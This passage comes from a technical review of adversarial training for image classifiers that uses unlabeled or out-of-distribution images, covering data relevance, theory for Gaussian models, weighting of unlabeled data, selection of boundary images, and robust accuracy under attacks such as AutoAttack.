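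*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* uses this method to make a detector of AI-generated images more robust, training against PGD with an l-infinity limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The detector lost little accuracy on unaltered images and did much better than the original detector under a 100-step attack, at both the training limit and twice that limit.

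## Unlabeled images from outside the test distribution

Images collected without human checking can differ from the test images in several ways. Some, such as a photograph of a garden shed, show none of the classes. Others show the right classes but come from a different source or have poorer quality.

A network can learn stable predictions without labels, but it matters which images it learns from. In the bound behind unsupervised adversarial training, the smoothness term is an average over images like those in the test set. If the test set contains frogs but no sheds, a network could keep its predictions stable around every photograph of a shed and still be easy to fool about frogs.

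### Images that show none of the classes

Carmon and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant images by replacing part of Tiny Images 500K with random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which rarely show any of the ten classes. Every mixture contained 500,000 images, and the share from Tiny Images 500K ranged from 0 to 100%. They used a small Wide ResNet 40-2 as the student to save computation. When trained without unlabeled images, this network had 81.3% clean accuracy and 52.1% robust accuracy under their tuned PGD attack.

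Robust accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of relevant images. A pool of only random images did no harm but had negligible benefit. The gain was noticeable when 50% of the pool came from Tiny Images 500K, and at 80% it was close to the gain from using that set alone. Only 90 to 95% of Tiny Images 500K is relevant, so the 80% mixture was about 72 to 76% relevant.

The certified-accuracy version of the method, which trains with random noise instead of attacks, was more sensitive to out-of-distribution images. When 0% or 20% of the unlabeled images came from Tiny Images 500K, the student did worse than one trained on the labeled images alone. Carmon and colleagues did not explain why these images harm noise-based training more.

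Because every mixture was the same size, mixtures with a lower share of relevant images also had fewer of them. The 20% mixture still contained 100,000 images from Tiny Images 500K. In another experiment, that many of these images used alone gave about half the benefit of the full set, so the 400,000 random images seem to have turned a gain into a loss in noise-based training. The comparison is inexact because the other experiment used a larger network and adjusted the length of training. For adversarial training, the results don't show whether the smaller gains came from the irrelevant images or from having fewer relevant ones.

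### The cost of irrelevant points in the Gaussian model

Carmon and colleagues also added irrelevant data to the Gaussian model, in which the two classes are clouds of points around μ and −μ. A share α of the unlabeled points comes from these clouds. The rest are pure noise centered on zero, but the teacher gives each of them a class anyway. The student's weights are then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \alpha\gamma\mu + \frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i\,\sigma z_i$$

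where γ is again the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones, counting only relevant points. Irrelevant points contribute as much noise as the others but no signal, so the signal shrinks by a factor of α. The noise falls with the square root of the number of points. Restoring the original ratio of signal to noise therefore takes 1/α² times as many points, and the condition for a robust error of at most 0.1% becomes

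$$\tilde n \;\ge\; \frac{288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{\alpha^2}$$

If half the points are relevant, self-training needs four times as many points in total and twice as many relevant ones. At 20%, it needs 25 times as many in total and five times as many relevant ones. A tighter proof could not remove the factor of 1/α², because Carmon and colleagues showed that, for some choices of μ, self-training does hardly better than guessing when the number of points is below a small constant times the same expression.

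The earlier worked example had 10,000 dimensions and a teacher built from one label. The table extends that example to irrelevant points, again setting every random quantity to its expected value.

| Unlabeled points | Robust error of the student |
|---|---|
| 100 relevant | 0.01% |
| 50 relevant | 0.9% |
| 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant | 10% |
| 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant | 0.01% |

Fifty irrelevant points raise the robust error from 0.9% to 10%, so it would be better to discard them. The theorem can also be read to mean that a pool of ñ points is worth about α²ñ fully relevant ones, so 500,000 points would be worth 405,000 if 90% were relevant, 125,000 if half were, and 20,000 if a fifth were.

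Carmon and colleagues consider their experiment roughly in line with the theory, which also predicts only a small loss when 80% of the data is relevant. But the theory is too pessimistic about adversarial training on wholly irrelevant images. The student in the Gaussian proof learns only from pseudo-labeled points, while half of each batch in the CIFAR-10 experiment consisted of labeled images. A linear classifier also applies the same weights to every point, so noise from irrelevant points affects all its predictions, whereas a deep network has more freedom to treat relevant and irrelevant images differently.

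### The right classes from another source

To measure the effect of changing the source of unlabeled images, Uesato and colleagues repeated their UAT++ experiment with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels but replaced the 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with 32,000 from their 200,000-image selection of Tiny Images.

The student trained with the Tiny Images reached 48.6% robust accuracy under 20-step iterative FGSM. This was 16.2 points above TRADES trained on the 4,000 labeled images alone, but 5.5 points below the result with CIFAR-10 images. The Tiny Images therefore provided about three quarters of the gain that the CIFAR-10 images did.

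Several differences may have contributed to the 5.5-point loss, and the experiment measures only their combined effect. The Tiny Images passed only automatic filters, so some probably show none of the ten classes. A teacher trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images may also mislabel more of the Tiny Images, and nobody can measure how many without true labels.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, used images further from the original source. They searched Bing for a small number of keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes and within hours collected 500,000 images, called Cheap-10, which no expert checked. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the search labels for 68% of the images. The other 32% may include both wrong search results and unfamiliar photographs that the classifier failed to recognize, so this figure is not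 the error rate of the pseudo-labels.

They then followed the method of Carmon and colleagues, with the same loss and type of network. The student reached 58.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network and 57.4% for a network first trained adversarially on labeled ImageNet images. Cheap-10 also improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same kinds of objects.

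With Tiny Images 500K, the same type of network reached 62.5% under a similar attack, a gain of 7.1 points over TRADES. Cheap-10 gave about half that gain, 3.4 points. The ratio is approximate because the two teams tuned their attacks separately. Half the gain is still useful for a few hours of searching, especially since 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of Tiny Images 500K, has been withdrawn by its creators.

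The stricter selection of images for Tiny Images 500K may partly explain the difference between the two sets. The photographs from Bing may also differ from CIFAR-10's in background, framing and lighting.

### Degraded images

Deng and colleagues created a controlled shift by adding random Gaussian noise to the 531,000 extra images in SVHN. The images still showed house numbers from the original source, so the strength of the noise determined how much they differed from the test images.

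A separate student was trained for each of four noise levels, using TRADES at a radius of 4/255. All four students had higher robust accuracy than one trained only on the 73,000 core images, but the gain shrank as the noise increased. In a separate test with noise-based training, extra images with a noise level of 0.15 also improved certified accuracy.

The result suggests that poor-quality images still contain useful information, at least when they show the right classes. Noise probably makes the teacher's labels less accurate too, so the smaller gain could come from worse labels as well as from unfamiliar inputs. The experiment also did not include blur or heavy compression, which remove detail that a network might need.

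### When a shift helps and when it hurts

Deng and colleagues analyzed shifted data in a more general version of the Gaussian model. They pass Gaussian points through a fixed nonlinear function, much as an image generator turns random numbers into pictures. The classifier then applies linear weights to a fixed set of features. The labeled classes have average feature vectors, or centers, μ₁ and μ₂, and the unlabeled classes have centers μ̃₁ and μ̃₂. They measure the shift by

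$$d_\nu = \frac{\max\left(\|\tilde\mu_1-\mu_1\|,\;\|\tilde\mu_2-\mu_2\|\right)}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}$$

If the unlabeled centers are 100 units apart and the one that moved further is 20 units from its labeled counterpart, the shift is 0.2.

Deng and colleagues' first result on shifted data is that self-training still works if $d_\nu$ is below some constant no greater than ¼. In high enough dimensions, a fixed number of labels and a number of unlabeled points proportional to ε²√d log d give a robust error of at most 1%. The requirement grows at the same rate without shift, apart from the logarithm. The student in the proof learns only from the shifted points, but in their experiments they got better results by also including the labeled images.

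The theorem also assumes that the data's spread in any one direction is at most of order d^¼. Deng and colleagues call this assumption relaxed because all data with bounded values, including images, are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are very rare. But bounded values don't guarantee such a small spread. A change in overall brightness moves all d pixel values together, so it can produce a spread of order √d.

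Deng and colleagues proved that when the shift is ½ or more, self-training with the worst choice of unlabeled data has a robust error of at least 49%, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes.

The ½ matters because if each center has moved by less than half the distance between the unlabeled centers, the line from one unlabeled center to the other must still point partly in the direction from one labeled center to the other. With a larger shift, the two directions can be perpendicular. Suppose the labeled centers are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the unlabeled ones are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each center has then moved by about 0.71 of the distance between the unlabeled centers. The labeled classes differ only in their first coordinate and the unlabeled ones only in their second, so the unlabeled classes provide no information about how to separate the labeled ones. Neither theorem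 covers shifts between ¼ and ½.

Deng and colleagues also give an example in which shifted data work at least as well as unshifted data. Every coordinate of μ is 2ε for the labeled data and ε for the shifted data, with the same noise in both. As the number of dimensions and unlabeled points grows, the student trained on shifted points has robust error no higher than the student trained on unshifted ones. They explain that training against attacks resembles ordinary training with an added penalty, and that the shifted points act like such a penalty. They also report that shifted data gave lower robust error in simulations.

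This result depends heavily on the chosen means. An attacker with radius ε can move a class center from 2ε to ε in every coordinate, so the shifted points are centered where attacked points would be. The original and shifted centers lie on the same line through zero, so training on either set leads towards weights that differ only in length, which doesn't affect a linear classifier's decisions. If the teacher is clearly better than chance, the two students become practically identical with enough data, and the theorem guarantees no minimum advantage for the student trained on shifted points. With limited data, the simulation result is surprising, because the shifted points have smaller means and equal noise, which should make the right direction harder to find.

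The shift in this example is exactly ½ by the paper's measure, which is large enough for the worst case to be almost as bad as guessing. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known. Moving both centers straight towards zero preserves the difference between the classes, while moving them sideways can destroy it.

Nobody knows the true centers for real photographs or which features to measure them in, so a practitioner cannot use the theorems to determine whether Cheap-10 is close enough to CIFAR-10. The theorems are still a reason to test a new source on a small scale before collecting half a million images from it.

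### Learning from unrelated images without trusting their labels

Images too different from the test distribution to pseudo-label may still help identify which features matter. Deng and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs. Eyes, ears and body shape help distinguish kinds of cats as well as kinds of dogs, although the best weights for these features differ. Unlabeled dog images could therefore help a cat classifier learn which features to use.

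In their model, only m of the d features distinguish the classes, and they are the same in both sources. An algorithm first finds these features by fitting two overlapping clusters to the unlabeled data. The classifier then learns from the labeled data alone, using only those features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed for robustness grows with √m instead of √d. If 100 of 10,000 features matter, √m is 10 and √d is 100, but at this size the logarithmic factors could cancel most of this reduction. Deng and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations.

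*Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia et al., 2023) uses unlabeled points to push a classifier's boundary out of the regions where those points are crowded, which is useful if the classes form clusters with sparser regions between them. For each unlabeled point, the method takes the classifier's current prediction as the label and lets an attacker alter the point, with a penalty on the attacker that grows with the size of the change. If a small change is enough to raise the loss, training penalizes the classifier.

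Their theory covers both robust and ordinary losses and allows the unlabeled points to come from a slightly shifted distribution. Unlike the analysis of Deng and colleagues, it doesn't require the two classes to be well separated. For a mixture of two Gaussian clouds with m labeled points in d dimensions, the method improves on using labels alone once the number of unlabeled points exceeds a constant times m²/d. This threshold rises with the number of labels, and is on the order of 100,000 points for 10,000 labels in 1,000 dimensions.

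Images known to be irrelevant could also serve as negative examples. Training a network to give all ten classes equal probability on a picture of a shed would discourage it from treating straight edges and flat walls as evidence of a truck. If the teacher labels the shed a truck, robust self-training has the opposite effect, because it trains the student to predict "truck" and to keep that prediction stable under attack.

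### Contaminated pools in ordinary semi-supervised learning

Researchers also study contaminated pools in ordinary semi-supervised learning. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that train on their own pseudo-labels, measuring clean accuracy but not adversarial robustness. They started with 40 labeled and 50,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, then added images from other datasets until these made up as much as half the unlabeled pool. They kept the number of relevant images the same, which avoids the problem in the mixing experiment of Carmon and colleagues, where more irrelevant images meant fewer relevant ones.

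The table shows clean accuracy for two of the methods when half the unlabeled images came from another dataset. FixMatch trains on an unlabeled image only if the model's confidence in its prediction is above a threshold. FlexMatch adjusts that threshold for each class.

| Images added to the pool | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 62.5% | 64.3% |
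| STL-10 (mostly the same classes) | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5% | 69.4% |

Images that resemble CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy the most. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the confidence threshold excludes more of the clearly unrelated images, but their measurements give this explanation little support for FixMatch. By the end of training, SVHN images, which show house numbers, passed its threshold about 2.8% as often as relevant images did, compared with 2.2% for CIFAR-100 images. SVHN images also lowered FlexMatch's accuracy by nearly ten points, so clearly unrelated images can also lower accuracy substantially. Results varied by several points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

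Clean accuracy can also hide changes in a network's predictions for the unlabeled images. When half the pool came from SVHN, FixMatch lost less than one point of accuracy, but its predictions for the unlabeled images became concentrated in a few classes. Chen and colleagues measure this concentration by the KL divergence between the average prediction and a uniform distribution over the classes. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.55.

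The STL-10 result seems to conflict with the experiments on robust accuracy. Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, yet its photographs reduced clean accuracy, while similar photographs increased robust accuracy for Uesato and colleagues and for Deng and colleagues. The number of labels may explain much of the difference. A network with four labels per class has little basis for recognizing a dog in an unfamiliar style of photograph, and it then trains on its own incorrect pseudo-labels. The teachers in the robustness experiments had at least 4,000 labels.

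Irrelevant images in the unlabeled pool can harm a robust student through its teacher as well as through the student's own training. In ordinary robust self-training, the teacher is not trained on the pool, so these images cannot make it less accurate. SNORD, which Wu and colleagues proposed for settings with very few labels, trains its teacher on the pool with FixMatch. Irrelevant images could then lower the quality of all the pseudo-labels, including those for relevant images.

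## How many unlabeled images to use, how to weight them and which to keep

Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. filled their pools with the highest-scoring images for each class, so enlarging a pool adds lower-scoring images that are less likely to show any of the ten classes. At some point the added images should stop helping. The published experiments give conflicting results on whether 500,000 images is already too many.

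### Robust accuracy and the size of the pool

Carmon and colleagues got roughly half as much gain in robust accuracy from 100,000 unlabeled images as from 500,000. They caution that the trend was hard to judge because they had difficulty tuning the training settings.

Uesato and colleagues trained UAT++ students on three pools and tested them with the MultiTargeted attack. Gowal and colleagues later built three new pools from 80 Million Tiny Images, following the procedure of Carmon and colleagues but ranking the images with a different classifier. They trained their students with plain adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels (UAT-FT) and measured robust accuracy with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

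| Unlabeled images | Uesato and colleagues: robust | Clean | Gowal and colleagues: robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52.64% | 86.04% | – | – |
| 200,000 | 53.35% | 85.85% | 57.29% | 90.95% |
| 500,000 | 48.99% | 78.34% | 59.12% | 90.68% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 58.89% | 91.00% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points in Gowal and colleagues' study. In the other study, it lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points and clean accuracy by 7.5 points. Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues' network had 50.80% robust accuracy, so 200,000 images gave 78% of the gain from 500,000.

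Robust accuracy was only 0.23 points lower with one million images than with 500K, and it varied by ±0.25 points when they trained the same student ten times on Tiny Images 500K. The second half million images therefore added nothing measurable in this setup. They took the drop as a sign that the pool had become too large, but it is too small to show that the extra images did harm.

The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of when a larger pool stops helping. In this model, the equivalent number of fully relevant images is the pool's size times the square of the fraction that is relevant, so 500,000 images that are 90% relevant are equivalent to 405,000 fully relevant ones. Adding another 500,000 helps only if more than about 37% of the new images are relevant. The combined million images are equivalent to 490,000 fully relevant ones if half of the new images are relevant, but only about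 300,000 if a fifth are. The true threshold is probably lower than 37%, because irrelevant images hurt adversarially trained students less than the model predicts.

The pools in the table all differ in relevance as well as size, because the larger ones extend further down the ranking. Random subsets of a single pool avoid this problem. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, used such subsets of Tiny Images 500K as a baseline for a selection method. They trained every student with TRADES on the same total number of images, counting repeats. With relevance and training length held constant, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.8% with 5,000 unlabeled images to 52.4% with 50,000, 54.2% with 100,000 and 57.6% with all 500,000.

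### Why 500,000 images helped one group and hurt another

The two studies that disagree differ in almost every part of the procedure.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Search word and classifier score | Classifier score |
| Repeated images in the largest pools | Yes, in classes that ran short | None mentioned |
| Student's loss | UAT++, with a KL term | Plain adversarial training |
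| Images per batch | 512 labeled, 4,096 unlabeled | 512 labeled, 512 unlabeled |
| Network | Wide ResNet 34-8 | Wide ResNet 28-10 |

Irrelevant images can't easily account for the size of the drop, although Uesato and colleagues blame them and say they are much more common in their largest pool. Their student with 500,000 extra images reached 48.99% robust accuracy, less than the 52.58% of the published TRADES network, which had no extra images. When Carmon and colleagues replaced their whole pool with random images, robust accuracy did not fall below that of a student with no extra images. Every image in the pool of Uesato and colleagues had also passed two relevance tests.

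Repeated images are another possible cause, since any wrong pseudo-label among them counts several times. But this affects only the rarer classes, and repetition alone seems unlikely to lower overall clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

Uesato and colleagues put eight unlabeled images in each batch for every labeled one but divided the loss on the unlabeled images by eight. This gave the labeled and unlabeled parts equal total weight, as Gowal and colleagues also did.

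The low clean accuracy suggests that the student underfit its training data. Uesato and colleagues did notice significant underfitting with their larger pools, with low robust accuracy even on the training images. The KL term in UAT++ could contribute because it limits fitting, but Carmon and colleagues gave their KL term an even larger weight and reached 89.7% clean accuracy with 500,000 images. Too little training is also an unlikely cause. By the last learning rate cut, after 22,000 updates, the UAT++ student had trained on each unlabeled image about 180 times, compared with about 20 times in Gowal and colleagues' whole training run.

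The training attacks also differed. Uesato and colleagues used an attack that maximizes the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the right one. Gowal and colleagues found that training against this attack can make a student look better under weak attacks than under strong ones. With Tiny Images 500K, a student trained this way scored 61.5% under 40-step PGD but 55.2% under their strongest attacks, compared with 58.4% for a student trained against the usual attack. The choice of attack may have lowered all three UAT++ results, but it doesn't explain the drop between 200,000 and 500,000 images, because both used the same training attack.

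No experiment isolates the cause. Training both kinds of student on both pools would show whether the images or the training method matters more. Until someone does this, the UAT++ result is weak evidence that 500,000 images are too many in general.

### How much each unlabeled image should count

Researchers usually set the weight of the unlabeled images through the make-up of each batch. If a share u of every batch is unlabeled, and there are n labeled and ñ unlabeled images in all, then each unlabeled image counts

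$$w = \frac{u}{1-u}\cdot\frac{n}{\tilde n}$$

times as much as a labeled one. With equal halves, 50,000 labeled images and 500,000 unlabeled ones, w is 0.1. With a million unlabeled images it is 0.05, so enlarging the pool without changing the batches makes each image count for less.

Gowal and colleagues tested different mixtures on Tiny Images 500K, using batches of 1,024 images and 19,500 updates each time.

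| Labeled to unlabeled images in each batch | Weight w | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 0.01 | 51.79% |
| 7:3 | 0.04 | 56.58% |
| 5:5 | 0.10 | 58.41% |
| 3:7 | 0.23 | 59.36% |
| 2:8 | 0.40 | 59.13% |
| 1:9 | 0.90 | 58.06% |

The best ratio was 3:7, which scored 0.95 points higher than equal halves. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the figure for equal halves comes from ten runs, while each of the others is the better of two runs, chosen on separate validation images. Robust accuracy changes little between 4:6 and 2:8. Giving unlabeled images too little weight lowers robust accuracy much more than giving them too much. At 1:9, an unlabeled image counts almost as much as a labeled one, and the student still comes within 1.3 points of the best result.

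On the pool of one million images, 3:7 was again the best ratio and raised robust accuracy by 1.32 points to about 60.2%. That exceeds the 59.12% from the new pool of 500,000 with equal halves, so at least part of the apparent limit at 500,000 came from the weighting. Gowal and colleagues did not report a 3:7 result for the smaller pool, so the two pools can't be compared directly at that ratio.

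They conclude that Tiny Images 500K matches CIFAR-10 well enough for the student to benefit from seeing it more often. Repeating the labeled images less may also help, because replacing some of the repeats with less familiar images could reduce robust overfitting. With equal shares of labeled and unlabeled images, the student sees each labeled image about 200 times and each unlabeled one about 20 times. At a labeled-to-unlabeled ratio of 3:7, it sees them about 120 and 28 times.

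Uesato and colleagues reduced the weight of their unlabeled images because they suspected that the shift away from CIFAR-10 did more harm than wrong pseudo-labels. They did not report testing other weights on the web images. The best weight could well be lower for a pool with more irrelevant images than Tiny Images 500K.

### Batch normalization with images from two sources

Mixing two kinds of image in a batch can also disturb the network's internal calculations. Most of these networks use batch normalization, which subtracts each internal feature's batch average and divides by its standard deviation over the batch, so every image affects how the network processes the others.

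Suppose a feature averages 1 on CIFAR-10 images and 2 on web images. In a combined batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images and 4,096 web images, the average is about 1.89. Subtracting this average centers the CIFAR-10 images on −0.89 instead of 0. Their center depends on which web images are in the batch, although the test set contains no web images.

Uesato and colleagues avoided this by passing the labeled and unlabeled images through the network separately, so each group had its own averages. They report that this helped slightly with Tiny Images. When the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10 itself, passing both groups through together gave better robust accuracy. They had kept each group's share of the batch in proportion to its size, so with 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled images, a batch of 128 held only about 14 labeled ones, too few for reliable averages. Instance normalization and group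 normalization, which do not average over the batch, gave slightly worse results.

### Larger networks, longer training and stronger attacks

Uesato and colleagues responded to underfitting by making the network deeper. With 200,000 unlabeled images, going from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy under MultiTargeted from 53.35% to 56.30%. Larger networks may help about as much without extra images, though. Gowal and colleagues trained the same range of networks with and without Tiny Images 500K, and going from a Wide ResNet 28-10 to a 46-20 added 2.7 points with the extra images and 2.4 without.

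Extra images call for longer training. Gowal and colleagues counted every 50,000 training images, labeled or not, as one epoch. With CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy was highest after 200 epochs. With the extra images, it was 53.2% after 100 epochs, 57.4% after 200, 58.4% after 400 and 57.0% after 800. So even a pool ten times the size of the labeled set only delays robust overfitting. Carmon and colleagues stopped training their main student after the equivalent of 200 epochs. The one-point improvement between 200 and 400 epochs suggests that they lost little robust accuracy by stopping then, although the two papers used different training losses.

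The attack takes up most of the training compute, since each update needs about one pass through the network per attack step and one more to adjust the weights. The table shows how the number of attack steps affected Gowal and colleagues' results.

| Attack steps in training | Approximate passes per update | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | With Tiny Images 500K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
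| 2 | 3 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 5 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 10 | 11 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 17 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Training with a two-step attack and the extra images gave higher robust accuracy than training with a 16-step attack and no extra images. Even with twice as many epochs, it needed only about a third as many passes through the network. Going from ten steps to 16 added only half a point and increased the computation per update by about half. With limited compute, it is therefore better to add unlabeled images before strengthening the attack.

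### Keeping images near the decision boundary

Ghosh and colleagues try to reduce the cost by keeping only the most useful part of the pool. An image near the boundary between two classes needs only a small change to cross it. They argue that such images are the most informative in adversarial training, while a student gains little from images that are already far from any boundary. Running an attack on every image would find the vulnerable ones, but this would use up much of the computing time they want to save. Their method instead uses the teacher's internal features:

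1. Train the teacher and pseudo-label the pool, as in ordinary robust self-training.
2. Pass each unlabeled image through the teacher and record the values in the layer just before the final classification. These values place the image at a point in the teacher's feature space.
3. Group the points into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that chooses cluster centers so as to minimize the total squared distance from each point to its nearest center.
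4. For each image, measure the distance d₁ to the nearest center and d₂ to the next nearest. A small difference d₂ − d₁ means that the image lies between two clusters and is probably close to a decision boundary.
5. Fill a chosen share of the smaller pool with the images that have the smallest differences, and draw the rest at random from the remaining images.
6. Train the student on the labeled images and the smaller pool.

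An image with distances of 3.0 and 3.2 to its two nearest centers ranks high because the difference is only 0.2. An image with distances of 1.0 and 5.0 is well inside a cluster and would enter the pool only through the random draw.

The random images keep the student from overfitting to unusual cases. Ghosh and colleagues got the best results with 40% boundary images when they kept a fifth of a generated CIFAR-10 pool, and with 60% when they kept a tenth of the real SVHN images. Even at 40%, boundary images are far more common than in the original pool.

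They tested the method on real images and on images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time on one graphics processor, excluding the time to train the teacher and generate the images.

| Full pool | Result with the full pool | Share kept | Random selection | Boundary selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500,000 real | 58.6% in 28.5 hours | 20% | 54.2% | 57.8% in 14.8 hours |
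| CIFAR-10, 1 million generated | 58.4% in 57.1 hours | 20% | 54.2% | 57.2% in 15.3 hours |
| SVHN, 531,000 real | 75.3% in 8.4 hours | 10% | 73.0% | 75.2% in 3.9 hours |
| SVHN, 1 million generated | 75.2% in 17.4 hours | 10% | 72.4% | 74.8% in 4.2 hours |

Ghosh and colleagues summarize their results as nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabeled data and a third to a quarter of the running time. The tenfold reduction in data holds only for SVHN. On CIFAR-10, keeping a tenth of the unlabeled images lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points with real images and 2.6 with generated ones. The running time fell to about a quarter with generated images but only to about half with real ones.

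Training on a smaller pool saves time only because it stops earlier, since an epoch is always 50,000 images. Ghosh and colleagues trained with the smaller CIFAR-10 pools for 100 epochs, compared with 200 for the full real pool and 400 for the full generated one. When they stopped training on the full real pool after 100 epochs, robust accuracy was 57.6%, almost the same as the 57.8% from boundary selection. At their rate of about 8.6 minutes per epoch, this would take slightly less time than selection. For real images, then, early stopping alone gives nearly the whole benefit. With generated images, the full pool reached only 55.9% after 100 epochs, so selection added 1.3 points.

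Full-length training on the full pools also did better when the learning rate fell along a cosine curve instead of in steps, reaching 59.8% with real images and 59.9% with generated ones. Boundary selection scored 2.0 and 2.7 points lower. It is a reasonable choice when computing time is short, but these results don't show that the other 80% of the images are redundant.

To avoid generating unwanted images, Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce images with a small d₂ − d₁. Generating 200,000 images this way gave 57.4% robust accuracy and took 15.7 hours in total, compared with 19.1 hours for generating a million and selecting a fifth, and 61.0 hours for generating and training on the full million.

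They also tried selection on a task where the classifier uses chest X-rays to distinguish patients with and without COVID-19. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53% with a random tenth of the unlabeled images, 56% with a selected tenth and 58% with all of them. This is weak evidence, because the test set has only about 170 images and a classifier that gives every X-ray the same answer would score about 50%.

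### Confident images and boundary images

Which images to keep probably depends on the starting collection. Carmon and colleagues built Tiny Images 500K from 65 million mostly irrelevant candidates by keeping the images that their selection network classified most confidently. In that collection, an image that fits no class well probably shows none of them, so a high score is a useful test of relevance. Ghosh and colleagues instead selected boundary images, but they started from Tiny Images 500K itself or from images generated to resemble the training data. In these pools, an image between two clusters is more likely to be an unusual cat or an ambiguous truck. Boundary selection on the unfiltered collection could fill the pool with irrelevant images.

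Choosing boundary images by k-means clustering worked better than choosing those with the teacher's lowest confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues used a fifth of Tiny Images 500K, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.8% with k-means, 54.5% with lowest confidence and 54.2% with random selection. They suggest that choosing by low confidence picks out noisy outliers, and that neural networks are often overconfident. They did not test the most confident images at the same pool size.

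Boundary images are also the ones a teacher is most likely to mislabel. This did not matter on SVHN, where training with a selected tenth of the extra images gave 86.3% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD with either pseudo-labels or true labels. But SVHN teachers make very few mistakes. The same comparison is impossible on Tiny Images 500K, which has no true labels, and nobody has yet run it on a dataset such as CIFAR-100, where teachers make many more errors.

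## Robust accuracy gained, under attack and with certificates

In 2019, both groups that added images from 80 Million Tiny Images reported record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues measured 62.5% for their student and 55.4% for the published TRADES network, which was trained without extra images. They used a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts at the usual radius of 8/255.

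They tuned this attack to lower their own student's accuracy as far as possible, so if the comparison favors either network, it probably favors TRADES. Raising the number of restarts from 5 to 20 lowered the student's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, and three training runs gave nearly identical results. The student also did better than TRADES at other radii, from about 2/255 to 10/255.

The student showed no gain over TRADES under one attack, Carlini–Wagner. Carmon and colleagues ran it on 1,000 test images, and the student scored 64.9% and TRADES 65.0%. TRADES scored almost ten points higher than it did under PGD, so the Carlini–Wagner attack must have missed many harmful changes, which makes it a poor way to compare the two networks.

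### The 2019 results under stronger attacks

Later attacks reduced both groups' figures by different amounts. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if anyone submits one. The table combines their AutoAttack figures for RST and TRADES with Croce and Hein's measurement for the best UAT++ network. The longer PGD attack had 200 steps and 20 restarts for UAT++, and 40 steps and five restarts for RST and TRADES.

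| Network | 20-step attack | Longer PGD with restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST, 28 layers | 63.1% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| UAT++, 106 layers | 63.65% | 61.10% | 56.03% |
| TRADES, 34 layers | 56.6% | 55.4% | 53.08% |

UAT++ is half a point ahead of RST under the 20-step attack but 3.5 points behind under AutoAttack. RST keeps its lead of about 6.5 points over TRADES under AutoAttack, while UAT++'s lead over TRADES shrinks from seven points to three. Uesato and colleagues had already found most of the drop in UAT++'s accuracy with the MultiTargeted attack, under which it scored 56.30%.

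UAT++ may have lost more because the margin-based attack used in its training caused gradient masking, in which a network's gradients misdirect attacks without the network being robust. Uesato and colleagues had checked for this with SPSA, an attack that estimates a direction from the network's outputs at many random points instead of computing a gradient. SPSA was weaker than the longer PGD attack, leaving the network with 64.9% accuracy. The loss also varied smoothly around the images they examined. But on some images where MultiTargeted succeeded and PGD failed, PGD reached different final losses from different starting points, which they took as evidence of gradient masking. The SPSA and smoothness results did not rule out a further drop of almost five points.

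The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A 34-layer UAT++ network beat TRADES, which has the same depth, by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 points under MultiTargeted. Uesato and colleagues also trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 alone, using plain adversarial training with their own training attack. It scored 47.10% under MultiTargeted, 6.25 points below UAT++. Both networks were trained with the same attack, but part of the difference may come from the KL term in UAT++.

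None of these figures measures resistance to changes outside the permitted radius. Croce and colleagues tested several networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 31.1% for the RST student and 22.0% for the network of Rice and colleagues, which was trained adversarially without extra images. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the full set of simulated corruptions.

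### The same training with and without the extra images

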